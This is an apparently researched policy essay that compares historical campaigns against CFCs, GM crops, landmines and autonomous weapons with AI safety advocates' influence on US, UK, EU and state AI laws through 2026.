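Many Americans stopped buying CFC sprays before any law required it, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs from most aerosols. Pumps and other gases could replace CFCs in sprays at little cost, but finding replacements for refrigerators was harder. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, cut back its research into substitutes around 1980, when further regulation began to look unlikely.

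Pressure to regulate CFCs further returned in the mid-1980s. The Natural Resources Defense Council sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1984, and the settlement set a deadline for the agency to decide whether to do so. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following year American producers said they would accept international limits. In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

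Haas gives much of the credit to an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and like-minded officials. Some of the officials worked at the EPA, the State Department and the United Nations Environment Programme, where they helped write negotiating positions and resisted attempts within the Reagan administration to weaken them.

Economists tend to point out how good the bargain was. The EPA estimated the costs and benefits for the United States up to 2075, in billions of 1985 dollars:

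| | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 1,363 | 3,575 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefit | 1,342 | 3,554 |

Each dollar spent under the treaty would bring the country about $170 in benefits, or about $65 if no other country acted. A government that believed these figures needed little persuasion to sign and had no reason to wait for others.

The two explanations overlap, because most of the treaty's expected benefits were prevented deaths from skin cancer, which could be estimated only with the scientists' models. But science alone did not determine policy. Britain and France had access to the same research and resisted deep cuts for longer, partly to protect their own producers. American companies expected stricter rules at home and wanted their foreign competitors to face them too. DuPont could also hope to sell more expensive substitutes.

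The order of events partly supports Haas. Negotiators in Montreal set aside the Antarctic ozone hole because scientists had not yet explained it. In March 1988 an international panel linked ozone loss to CFCs, and within days DuPont promised to stop making them. The company's earlier decision to cut its research also suggests that the threat of regulation helped produce the substitutes. Governments therefore took up the problem in large part because of experts, though the low cost helps explain why so many agreed to solve it.

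The treaty has become stricter over time. In 1990 its members agreed to phase out CFCs completely and to help poorer countries pay for the change. Limits on trade with countries outside the treaty gave those countries another reason to join, and every member of the United Nations eventually did. In 2018 scientists reported unexpected new emissions of one CFC, which they later traced largely to eastern China. The emissions fell after the discovery. Scientists expect the Antarctic ozone hole to close in the 2060s.

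### How Europe turned against GM crops

Green parties and environmental groups had been asking for stricter rules on genetic engineering since the 1980s, when most Europeans had never heard of it. In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with mad cow disease, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. American GM soya began arriving in Europe that year. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly.

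After mad cow disease and Dolly the sheep, newspapers began to write about GM crops more often and more critically, although neither had anything to do with the crops. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM crops rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France, from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain. GM seeds could save farmers money, but they gave shoppers little benefit and a new reason to worry.

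Campaigners used this distrust well. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, handed out leaflets at supermarkets, and the British chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients in March 1998. Other large European chains had followed by spring 1999. Some activists destroyed experimental fields, often secretly, to make trials too expensive. The number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002.

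Several governments banned GM crops that the European Union had already approved. In June 1999 five of them said they would block any new approvals. Member states had to vote on each crop, so the five could create a moratorium without a law. The Union did not approve another crop until 2004, and by then it had passed strict rules on safety assessment and labelling. Companies had also come to want a common European system, because each country was setting its own rules.

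The biotechnology industry was much richer than its opponents. Worldwide sales of GM seed grew from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999, and Monsanto, the best-known seller, spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign in 1998. But Monsanto had few European allies with as much to lose. European supermarkets lost little by buying conventional soya instead, and Green parties had joined the governments of France and Germany.

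Expert opinion did not favour the campaigners. In 2010 a European Commission review of 130 research projects concluded that GM crops were not inherently riskier than conventionally bred ones. The World Trade Organization had ruled in 2006 that the moratorium broke trade rules. Yet by 2018 European farmers were growing GM crops on less than 100,000 hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

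The effect of the protests is hard to separate from that of mad cow disease. Activists had made similar arguments for a decade without much success, so the food scare was probably necessary. But it was the campaigners who picked GM crops as the next thing to fear, and they already had organisations ready when the public started to listen.

### The return of gene editing

Europe's strict rules on GM crops have outlasted the moratorium. According to Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *UPDATE ON GENE EDITING IN AGRICULTURE IN THE EU*, the studies needed for approval often add several tens of millions of euros to the cost of developing a crop, which in effect limits the market to large multinationals. Protesters who disliked Monsanto's power had helped create these rules, which few of its smaller rivals could afford to follow.

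Gene editing then made the rules harder to defend. Older methods usually add DNA from another species, while newer tools such as CRISPR can change a few letters of a plant's own DNA. Regnault-Roger and colleagues report that 92 per cent of the edits in published research are small changes that switch a gene off. Inspectors generally cannot tell such an edit from a natural mutation. Even so, the EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that edited plants fell under the GM rules.

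On 17 June 2026 the EU adopted Regulation 2026/1388, which divides plants made with new genomic techniques into two categories. Plants in category 2 stay under the existing GM rules (European Parliament, *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture*, 2026). Category 1 is for plants with a small number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials have checked that a plant qualifies, they will treat it like a conventional plant. Plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides cannot enter category 1, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, which reproduces much of the Parliament's announcement. The regulation applies two years after it enters into force, so it will have little effect before 2028.

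ISAAA, which promotes crop biotechnology, reports in *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) that a coalition of 30 farming and food organisations welcomed the EU's regulation on new genomic techniques (NGTs), which took over eight years to negotiate. Opponents said in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) that the European Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders.

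The scientists who favoured looser rules have therefore partly won, 27 years after the moratorium began. They had help from farmers' organisations, seed companies, and politicians worried about drought and foreign competition. The exclusions also suggest that the old campaign still has some influence, since the most widely grown GM crops either tolerate herbicides or make their own insecticide.

### What AI protesters take from the GM case

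People who want a pause in AI development have found the European story encouraging. One of them, who had joined AI protests, compared the movements against GM crops and AI in 2023, after 70 to 80 hours of research and a survey of six historians. Both technologies were new, profitable and backed by powerful companies, and neither had yet caused an obvious disaster. The GM protests were also fairly small; the campaigner found no case in the late 1990s of tens of thousands of people marching against the crops, and thought that a few dozen AI protesters could similarly attract a lot of press attention.

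The comparison also produced practical advice for AI protesters. They should talk less about the probability of extinction and more about injustice, such as a few executives taking a risk on everyone's behalf. They should look for allies with their own interests at stake, such as artists whose work companies use to train AI models, and should not sabotage chip factories, because sabotage would probably turn the public against them. The campaigner was pessimistic mainly because almost no politicians supported a pause, whereas the GM protesters had allies in several governments.

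A companion study of other technologies estimated that protests had raised the chance of Europe's GM moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points, of the early national bans on CFCs by 5 to 25 points, and of Germany's exit from nuclear power by 10 to 30 points. These are rough guesses, based in most cases on a few hours' reading.

The first version of these estimates also contained an instructive mistake, which a reader pointed out. It took the chance that a restriction would have happened without protests and subtracted it from 100 per cent. But an event that happened was not necessarily certain to happen. The correct calculation is:

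influence = chance with protests − chance without protests

If a moratorium had a 30 per cent chance without protests and a 60 per cent chance with them, the protests added 30 percentage points. The original method would have credited them with 70. People who evaluate successful campaigns can easily make this mistake because they already know the outcome.

Readers of the two studies raised several other objections. One noted that most people with technical knowledge consider Europe's GM rules a mistake, so the case shows that protesters can win whether or not they are right. Another worried that politicians who respond to public fear will regulate the wrong things, perhaps restricting useful AI systems while leaving dangerous ones alone. On this view, campaigners should point politicians towards the scientists, as happened with CFCs, which works only if the scientists agree with each other.

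The campaigner also thought the AI industry probably spent no more on lobbying than biotechnology companies had in the 1990s. A critic replied that organisations lobbying on AI in the United States had spent $957 million on lobbying in 2023, though that figure covers every subject they lobbied on. AI companies have grown a great deal since then, so the comparison with Monsanto now looks too optimistic. Governments also think AI matters to their economic and military strength in a way that soya never did.

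Finally, people were already using CFCs and GM crops when governments restricted them, but people who fear advanced AI want restrictions before anyone builds the most dangerous systems. The companion study has one example of protesters stopping a technology that early, though they were opposing a university with a reputation to protect, which is much easier to stop than a company that has invested billions. In 2021 Harvard researchers planned to test a balloon in northern Sweden for later experiments on reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, and several environmental groups objected, and Harvard's advisory committee put the flight on hold about a month later.

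The strongest lesson from the GM case is probably that preparation matters. Campaigners could not have predicted mad cow disease, but they could use it because they had spent ten years building organisations. The case is weaker evidence that an expert movement can do the same, since most of the specialists were on the losing side.

### Fourteen months to a landmine ban

By the mid-1990s, governments had spent years discussing landmines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN agreement whose members decide by consensus. The countries that used mines most could therefore block a ban. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of charities and other groups, wanted a ban with no exceptions.

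In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, ended a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes how Canada worked with the campaigners and a group of small and middle powers, and avoided the UN's consensus rule. When the United States asked for exceptions in the final negotiations, the other governments refused, and the United States did not join. In December 1997, 122 countries signed. The treaty requires its members to destroy their stockpiled mines within four years and clear their minefields within ten.

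The campaign won the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize, and the Nobel committee called the treaty "to a considerable extent a result of their important work". That seems right, though Axworthy's gamble may have mattered as much. The campaign combined expertise with publicity. Surgeons and mine clearers could describe the injuries from experience, and in January 1997 photographers followed Diana, Princess of Wales, through a minefield in Angola.

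Most of the countries that signed the ban also gave up fairly little military strength, because their armies had plenty of other weapons. In 1996 the International Committee of the Red Cross published a study, endorsed by military officers, that found no conflict in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in the outcome.

The landmine treaty has had considerable practical results. Global Rift reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in total, and that the number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. The treaty also encouraged a similar ban on cluster munitions in 2008, according to MAG (2026), a mine-clearing charity. The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty, but for years even the main holdouts largely avoided using landmines.

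Russia's invasion of Ukraine led some members of the land mine treaty to reconsider giving up the weapons. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland began to withdraw in 2025, and the last withdrawal, Poland's, took effect in February 2026. Ukraine says it has suspended the treaty during the war, although the treaty does not allow suspension. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined and that the treaty has 162 members.

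The five countries that withdrew are only 3 per cent of what would otherwise be 167 members, but they border Russia or lie close to it, and had more reason than most to think they might need mines. Finland and Poland had joined only in 2012. A country that expects no invasion gives up very little by staying in, so its membership is a weak test of the rule.

Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most in five years. About half of these casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. The rise is therefore mostly evidence of the treaty's limited reach, and the withdrawals from it had not taken effect for most of that year.

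### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

Human rights groups and other organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013, hoping to ban weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. Jody Williams, who had coordinated the landmine campaign, helped start it. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, organised an open letter supporting a ban, which thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed.

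Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in the same UN forum that had failed to ban landmines. In 2024, 166 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution calling for more talks on these weapons and three voted against, but the resolution is not binding. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted treaty negotiations to begin by the end of 2026.

A week-long conference on autonomous weapons in Geneva ended early on 21 November 2026, after an all-night session, without an agreement to negotiate binding rules. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed such negotiations. More than 100 states wanted a new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Russia blocked formal negotiations, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold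 a machine accountable’* (2026). The 128 members of the convention agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028, and it may contain no legal obligations.

ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists blamed the United States as well as Russia. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a significant achievement but admitted that people could view it pessimistically. Beatrice Fihn, who leads an advocacy group on international law, thought the governments had merely put off the decision for two more years.

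The campaign against autonomous weapons shares many of the landmine campaign's advantages, including experienced organisers, sympathetic middle powers and support from many experts. But its opponents have more to lose, because several major powers think these weapons may decide future wars, whereas generals could manage without landmines. Landmines had also injured people for decades before the ban, while the use of drones that select their own targets is still fairly limited.

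The consensus rule is only part of the explanation. In 1995 the same forum banned lasers designed to blind soldiers, which no army had yet used widely. Military powers saw little value in them, and public disgust was easy to arouse. The forum can therefore reach consensus, but only on weapons that every powerful member is willing to give up.

Supporters of a ban could follow Axworthy's example by leaving the forum and negotiating without Russia and the United States. This would probably produce a treaty sooner. More than 100 states are interested, which would provide enough signatures, and the treaty might create a stigma that affects countries outside it. But it would be less certain to change what armies do, because it would initially bind few of the leading developers. Compliance would also be harder to check than with mines. Inspectors can watch a country destroy its mines, but an army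 might turn a remotely controlled drone into an autonomous one with a software update.

### Do divided experts lose influence?

Stix and Maas think experts have much more influence if they present a united front. In 2021, they were worried about a split between AI specialists focused on current harms, such as biased algorithms, and those concerned about much more powerful future systems.

Stix and Maas use nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, as their example of a divided community. In 2003 Eric Drexler, who had popularised the idea of tiny machines that build things molecule by molecule, debated in print with Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who thought such machines were impossible. They argue that the quarrel gave the public a caricature of the field and wasted a chance to engage politicians in its responsible development. They contrast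 this dispute with Asilomar and with the campaign for limits on missile defence.

As a remedy, they propose an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law for when people agree on what to do but disagree about why. It suits cases where the underlying dispute is hard to resolve and a decision is urgent. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is one of their examples. In AI, a specialist concerned about discrimination and another concerned about catastrophe might both support independent testing of models without either having to persuade the other.

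This advice is sensible, but there is little historical evidence for it. Stix and Maas describe each case in a paragraph and say only that division "may have contributed" to nanotechnology's lack of influence. Politicians had other reasons to ignore its risks, including the absence of any accident. Division did not stop Congress from authorising $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research the same month the debate appeared in print.

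The other cases only partly support the idea. Atmospheric scientists became more united between 1985 and 1988, and CFC policy became stricter. But biologists were openly divided over recombinant DNA by 1977, with some prominent scientists wanting tighter controls, and those who opposed legislation still got their way. Plant scientists mostly agreed that GM crops were safe, but they lost to the protesters for two decades. Unity seems to help experts most when officials are already willing to listen. United experts could not make European shoppers trust them, and they have not persuaded Russia to give up a weapon it wants.

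| Campaign | Who mobilised | Strength of opposition | Was there a substitute? | How long the rule lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | The researchers themselves | Weak, with almost no industry yet | Yes, safer laboratories and weakened bacteria | Strict guidelines from 1976 to 1978, then looser ones for decades |
| Ozone | Scientists, officials, environmental lawyers and some consumers | Strong at first, much weaker after 1986 | Yes, at modest cost | In force since 1989, and tightened several times |
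| European GM crops | Environmental and consumer groups, farmers | Rich companies with few European allies | Yes, conventional crops | Moratorium from 1999 to 2004; strict rules remain, with exemptions expected from 2028 |
| Landmines | Charities, mine clearers and middle powers | Major military powers, which stayed out | Yes, other weapons | In force since 1999; five members had left by February 2026 |
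| Autonomous weapons | Human rights groups, AI researchers and over 100 states | Major military powers, which can block consensus | Partly, weapons under human control | No binding rule by December 2026 |

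## What has AI safety advocacy changed in law so far?

AI safety advocates helped write the California and New York laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Congress had not passed a comparable law by early December 2026. The advocates' more ambitious proposals, such as requiring a government licence to build these models, have not become law anywhere in the United States.

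Their influence has differed a good deal between the four policy stages:

| Policy stage | Advocates' influence | Best evidence | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Moderate | They had specialists and proposals ready when governments became interested in 2023 | ChatGPT's release in 2022, and more alarming models in 2026 |
| Drafting | Strong | Wording from California's law recurs in other states' laws and a federal bill | Companies and academics shaped some of the same clauses |
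| Passage | Moderate in a few states, weak in Congress | Groups from the movement sponsored California's law | Democrats control those states |
| Implementation | Moderate in Britain, little tested elsewhere | Specialists run Britain's institute for testing models | Companies choose to cooperate with it |

### Where the money comes from

Most of the movement's money has come from Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its main donors are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The table gives rough estimates of what the largest funders spend on AI safety.

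| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grant-maker for Moskovitz and Tuna | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to several rich donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant-maker for Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Swiss non-profit | $30 million | $100 million |
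| OpenAI Foundation | Non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million |

Coefficient supplied about three-quarters of these five funders' total in 2025, and its share should fall below 60 per cent in 2026. Some gifts may be counted twice, because funders also give through one another. The OpenAI Foundation is an odd member of this group because its wealth depends on a company that many of the proposed laws would restrict.

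Most of this money pays for research, much of it on technical questions such as how to test a model, so the movement's lobbying budget is smaller than these sums suggest. By one estimate, less than 3 per cent of AI safety funding goes to advocacy. The share is small partly because foundations are taxed on their lobbying.

Think tanks have received some of the largest policy grants. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. In spring 2023 it gave the RAND Corporation, which has advised the US government since the 1940s, more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity.

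### The fellows in Senate offices

Those grants became widely known in October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The investigation focused on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created the year before. Horizon was paying more than a dozen specialists to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators leading Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow in their office working on AI or biosecurity.

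Federal law allows non-profits to pay such fellows, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science has a similar programme. But Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not draft laws on subjects where their backers might gain. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, a leading AI company, in 2021. He told Politico that any profit would go back into philanthropy. Other critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions.

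Horizon replied that it did not choose fellows for their views or send them to particular offices. In a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had said the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it valued ideological diversity.

The investigation showed that the network had excellent access, but not that it had changed a law. Its best evidence of persuasion concerns Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who said in April 2023 that he had shared a proposal for licensing advanced AI with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He testified to a Senate panel that September, and Senator Mitt Romney said testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley also proposed licensing that year. The specialists had helped put the idea on the agenda, but Congress did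 not pass it.

Like the early conservative legal movement, the fellowships invest in people, and their donors may have to wait as long for results as that movement's did. One fellow had already joined the permanent staff of the Senate Commerce Committee when Politico wrote about the programme.

### An order that lasted fifteen months

The network had more success with the White House. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the government when they trained very large models and to share the results of their safety tests. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that probably no model had reached at the time. The order also directed federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened their orders, a rule much like the one in the biologists' invented bill.

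That December, Politico reported that RAND staff had helped draft the order, including the reporting requirements. Ben Buchanan, a White House official who worked on it, had come from CSET. This is good evidence that the network influenced the drafting by supplying information and placing staff.

The evidence that the AI safety network caused Biden's 2023 executive order on AI is weaker. ChatGPT became very popular within weeks of its release in November 2022, and governments wanted to be seen responding. The leading companies had already promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their models. Biden's deputy chief of staff said that watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with a villainous AI had added to the president's worries. Most of the order dealt with other subjects, such as discrimination, jobs and immigration, on which other groups had lobbied. Biden would probably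 have issued some AI order without the safety network, but it might not have included the computing threshold.

On his first day in office in January 2025, President Trump repealed President Biden's executive order on AI. His administration kept the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up as a result of the order to test models, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). An office with trained staff is apparently harder to abolish than a requirement, and later bills could build on the existing agency.

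### Britain built an institute and passed no law

Britain created its own testing body in 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, gave a taskforce £100 million and appointed Ian Hogarth to lead it. Hogarth, an investor, had recently written about the danger of "God-like AI". That November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Politico wrote at the time that British policy on advanced AI was largely dominated by researchers connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good.

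Sunak had his own reasons to be interested. He wanted Britain to have a leading role in a new technology after leaving the European Union, and hosting a summit at Bletchley Park gave it that role. The specialists offered a plan that suited him and then provided many of the staff.

The institute tests models before and after release, but companies give it access voluntarily because no British law requires them to. Before winning the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced them by December 2026. The movement therefore got much of what it wanted in Britain at the implementation stage without getting a law passed. It has real influence for as long as companies and ministers find the arrangement useful.

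### Europe added the largest models

The first draft of the European Union's AI Act, in April 2021, covered particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, and had no rules for general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons, lobbied for the Act to cover them. In May 2022 the French government, which was chairing the member states' negotiations, proposed rules for these models.

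That was six months before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT cannot be the reason the subject first entered the text, though it helps explain why the final rules were so much stronger. The timing is consistent with the institute having made a difference but doesn't prove it, since officials could see for themselves that a law that regulated each use separately would miss a system with thousands of uses.

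The rules were nearly dropped in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding duties. France had a promising AI company, Mistral, to protect. The compromise in December put light duties on most general-purpose models and heavier ones on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of those models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

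These duties have applied since August 2025, and companies can be fined for breaching them from August 2026. A voluntary code sets out how to comply. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who warns of catastrophic risks, chaired one of the groups that drafted it, so specialists from the movement or close to it also influenced how the law is implemented. Meta refused to sign the code but is still bound by the law.

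### California's veto and what survived it

California's SB 1047 is one of the clearest cases of the AI safety movement helping to write a bill from the start. The state allows outside groups to formally sponsor bills that legislators introduce. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 with three sponsors: the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth-led group Encode, and Economic Security California Action, which works on economic policy. The Center for AI Safety's charity had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy.

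The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or comparable damage, and to be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress opposed it. In August, partly at Anthropic's request, Wiener removed a proposed state regulator and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Both houses passed the bill easily, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them.

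Newsom then asked for advice from a group of academics co-led by Fei-Fei Li, who had criticised SB 1047. Their June 2025 report recommended disclosure, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, and Wiener rewrote his new bill, SB 53, along those lines. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored it with a newer group, the Secure AI Project. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

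New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. Assembly Member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote a bill that would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm. The legislature passed it in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it that December only after the sponsors accepted changes that brought it close to California's law.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | RAISE Act (takes effect in January 2027) |
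|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Duty to take care against catastrophe | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut models down | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audits | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | Usually 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | A share of the model's training cost | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The provisions that survived in both states mainly require disclosure. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars will hardly notice a $1 million fine, though it may care about the publicity. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) points out that a company can comply with California's law by publishing very little. Elon Musk's xAI did so with a "barebones" safety plan, although Musk often talks about the danger of superintelligence.

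The vetoed bill, SB 1047, was only a partial failure, because it had a successor, SB 53, within a year, whereas supporters of the 2009 climate bill had nothing for years. California's Democrats still had their majority, Wiener was still a senator, and the veto had led to an expert group whose advice he could use. SB 53 may also have looked moderate to companies because they had just fought a stricter bill, though nobody has shown this.

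### Nine legislators on Signal

The state laws resemble one another partly because the legislators talk to each other. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* describes a private Signal group chat called "Frontier AI Legislators", which Bores founded. Its nine members come from seven states and include Wiener. They share bill wording and compare what lobbyists have told them. Bores said lobbyists were going from state to state and sometimes telling people different things.

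The group changed at least one provision. Bores and his co-sponsor dropped a section on outside audits from the RAISE Act because other members of the group feared that lobbyists would cite its weak wording to oppose stricter rules elsewhere. Illinois, one of the seven states, later passed a law that requires audits.

Bullock expects those audits to disappoint. AI companies will choose and pay their own auditors, so auditors may compete to be the least troublesome. Illinois has not given any agency explicit power to write detailed audit rules. He calls the provisions well designed and attributes the problem to how little a state government can do to supervise a complex industry based elsewhere.

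The legislators deserve at least as much credit for this coordination as the donors' network. Bores and Wiener look like policy entrepreneurs in Kingdon's sense, and they had allies who wanted the same thing before any lobbyist arrived. Hall and Deardorff's theory predicts that advocates will be most useful to legislators like them. Vermont's Monique Priestley, another member, described AI legislation as isolating work for the one or two people in a state house who attempt it.

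Party control is the other obvious explanation. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, compared the states where legislators introduced 385 AI bills. Activity tended to be high in states with either a young population and Democratic-leaning voters, or high incomes and a Democratic governor. California, New York and Illinois have both combinations. States with Republican-leaning voters were generally much less active.

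This probably explains much about where such laws can pass, but less about what they contain. The study counted bills introduced on all AI subjects, including faked videos, and most Democratic states have no law on catastrophic risk. Such laws passed where a legislator had taken up the subject and advocates had a text to offer. All three also exist amid strong industry lobbying, which may explain why their demands are modest.

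Bullock found that the disclosure rules that followed in New York and Illinois were substantially identical to California's, and that a draft federal bill had copied some of them almost word for word. These similarities are the kind of documentary evidence that process tracing needs, and the best evidence that expert advocates have influenced AI law at the drafting stage. However, Newsom's academics and Anthropic also influenced the shared text.

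### Why the Senate voted 99 to 1

In 2025 the AI industry's allies in Congress tried to block state AI laws. In May the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them as part of a large budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, offered a compromise that would have let states protect children and online privacy, according to DC Journal. The compromise failed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

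The lopsided result overstates support for AI regulation, because the vote nearly went the other way. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had agreed to the compromise with Cruz but withdrew because she thought it would not protect children or musicians. Once the moratorium was clearly going to lose, its supporters had no reason to defend it on the record, and Cruz himself voted to remove it.

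The moratorium might well have failed without AI safety advocates, who were only one part of the opposition. Seventeen Republican governors and a bipartisan group of 40 attorneys general objected, and they were defending their states' powers as much as any AI policy. Child-safety groups could point to a concrete harm, and they had Blackburn's attention.

Supporters of the moratorium tried again that autumn, when House leaders considered adding it to the annual defence bill, which Congress is widely expected to pass (Tech Policy Press). They dropped the idea in early December. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credits the defeat to a coalition that included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, child-safety groups and AI safety advocates. It also blames the industry's allies for asking states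 to give up their laws without offering a serious federal law in return. The defence act contained only limited rules on AI, such as a requirement that intelligence agencies track how well their models perform (Tech Policy Press).

These were defensive victories, which lobbyists win far more often than they win new laws. The victories also depended on officials and voters in every state who had their own reasons to care, and an expert movement lacks such people. Safety advocates probably contributed by helping to keep the groups in touch and explaining what the technical clauses would do.

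On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal infrastructure money from states that kept them. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) described an earlier draft that gave the Justice Department 30 days to set up a task force for the lawsuits. An executive order cannot pre-empt state law by itself, so the states' laws remained valid unless a court ruled otherwise. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act within days of the order, and California's AI safety law took effect three weeks after it.

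### 406 meetings and no money

Some of the movement's organisations failed during the same period. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) spent two years asking Congress for what it called strong AI safety legislation. Its model bill would have created a licensing system with independent audits and emergency powers. CAIP counted 406 meetings with congressional staff and held eight briefings that reached more than 150 staffers. It ran out of money and closed in 2025.

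CAIP's clearest achievement was getting three legislators' offices to accept its edits to their bills. One of those edits gave a safety office more power. CAIP also endorsed about a dozen bills, and was the only group listed as endorsing one on screening synthetic DNA. Congress never came close to passing the licensing system.

Former staff say CAIP closed partly because it hired too quickly, some employees did not suit their jobs, and two founding members left after disagreements about direction. They also complained that funders preferred research and held advocacy to a very high standard. By one count, AI governance groups employed about three researchers for every advocate. Many foundations and company matching schemes also do not give to organisations that mainly lobby.

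Funders had a reasonable argument for caution. A bad research paper wastes money, but clumsy lobbying can turn one party against a policy or help pass a poor law. CAIP tried to reduce this risk by working with offices from both parties. Its defenders reply that AI was becoming a partisan subject regardless of what CAIP did.

The case looks like the channelling that climate funders practised. But a badly run group might have closed no matter who funded it. And more money probably would not have won a licensing law in 2024, when few members of Congress felt any urgency about AI and almost none had constituents asking for such a law. Camp and colleagues' experiments give little reason to expect that another 400 meetings would have helped.

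### Congress after Mythos

The issue became more urgent in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Bullock describes a remarkable change in the Trump administration, which had spent months dismissing such risks. On 2 June Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government 30 days' notice before releasing such models. The Lexington Institute's *The Obernolte-Trahan AI Proposal* attributes the order to fear of what Mythos could do. Ten days later the administration used export controls to stop foreigners from using a related Anthropic model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public.

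Mythos was a focusing event caused by a company's engineers. Advocates had warned for years about models with such abilities without persuading the administration to act. But they had prepared texts and trained people who could use the opportunity, as Ashton Carter's team had done for Nunn and Lugar.

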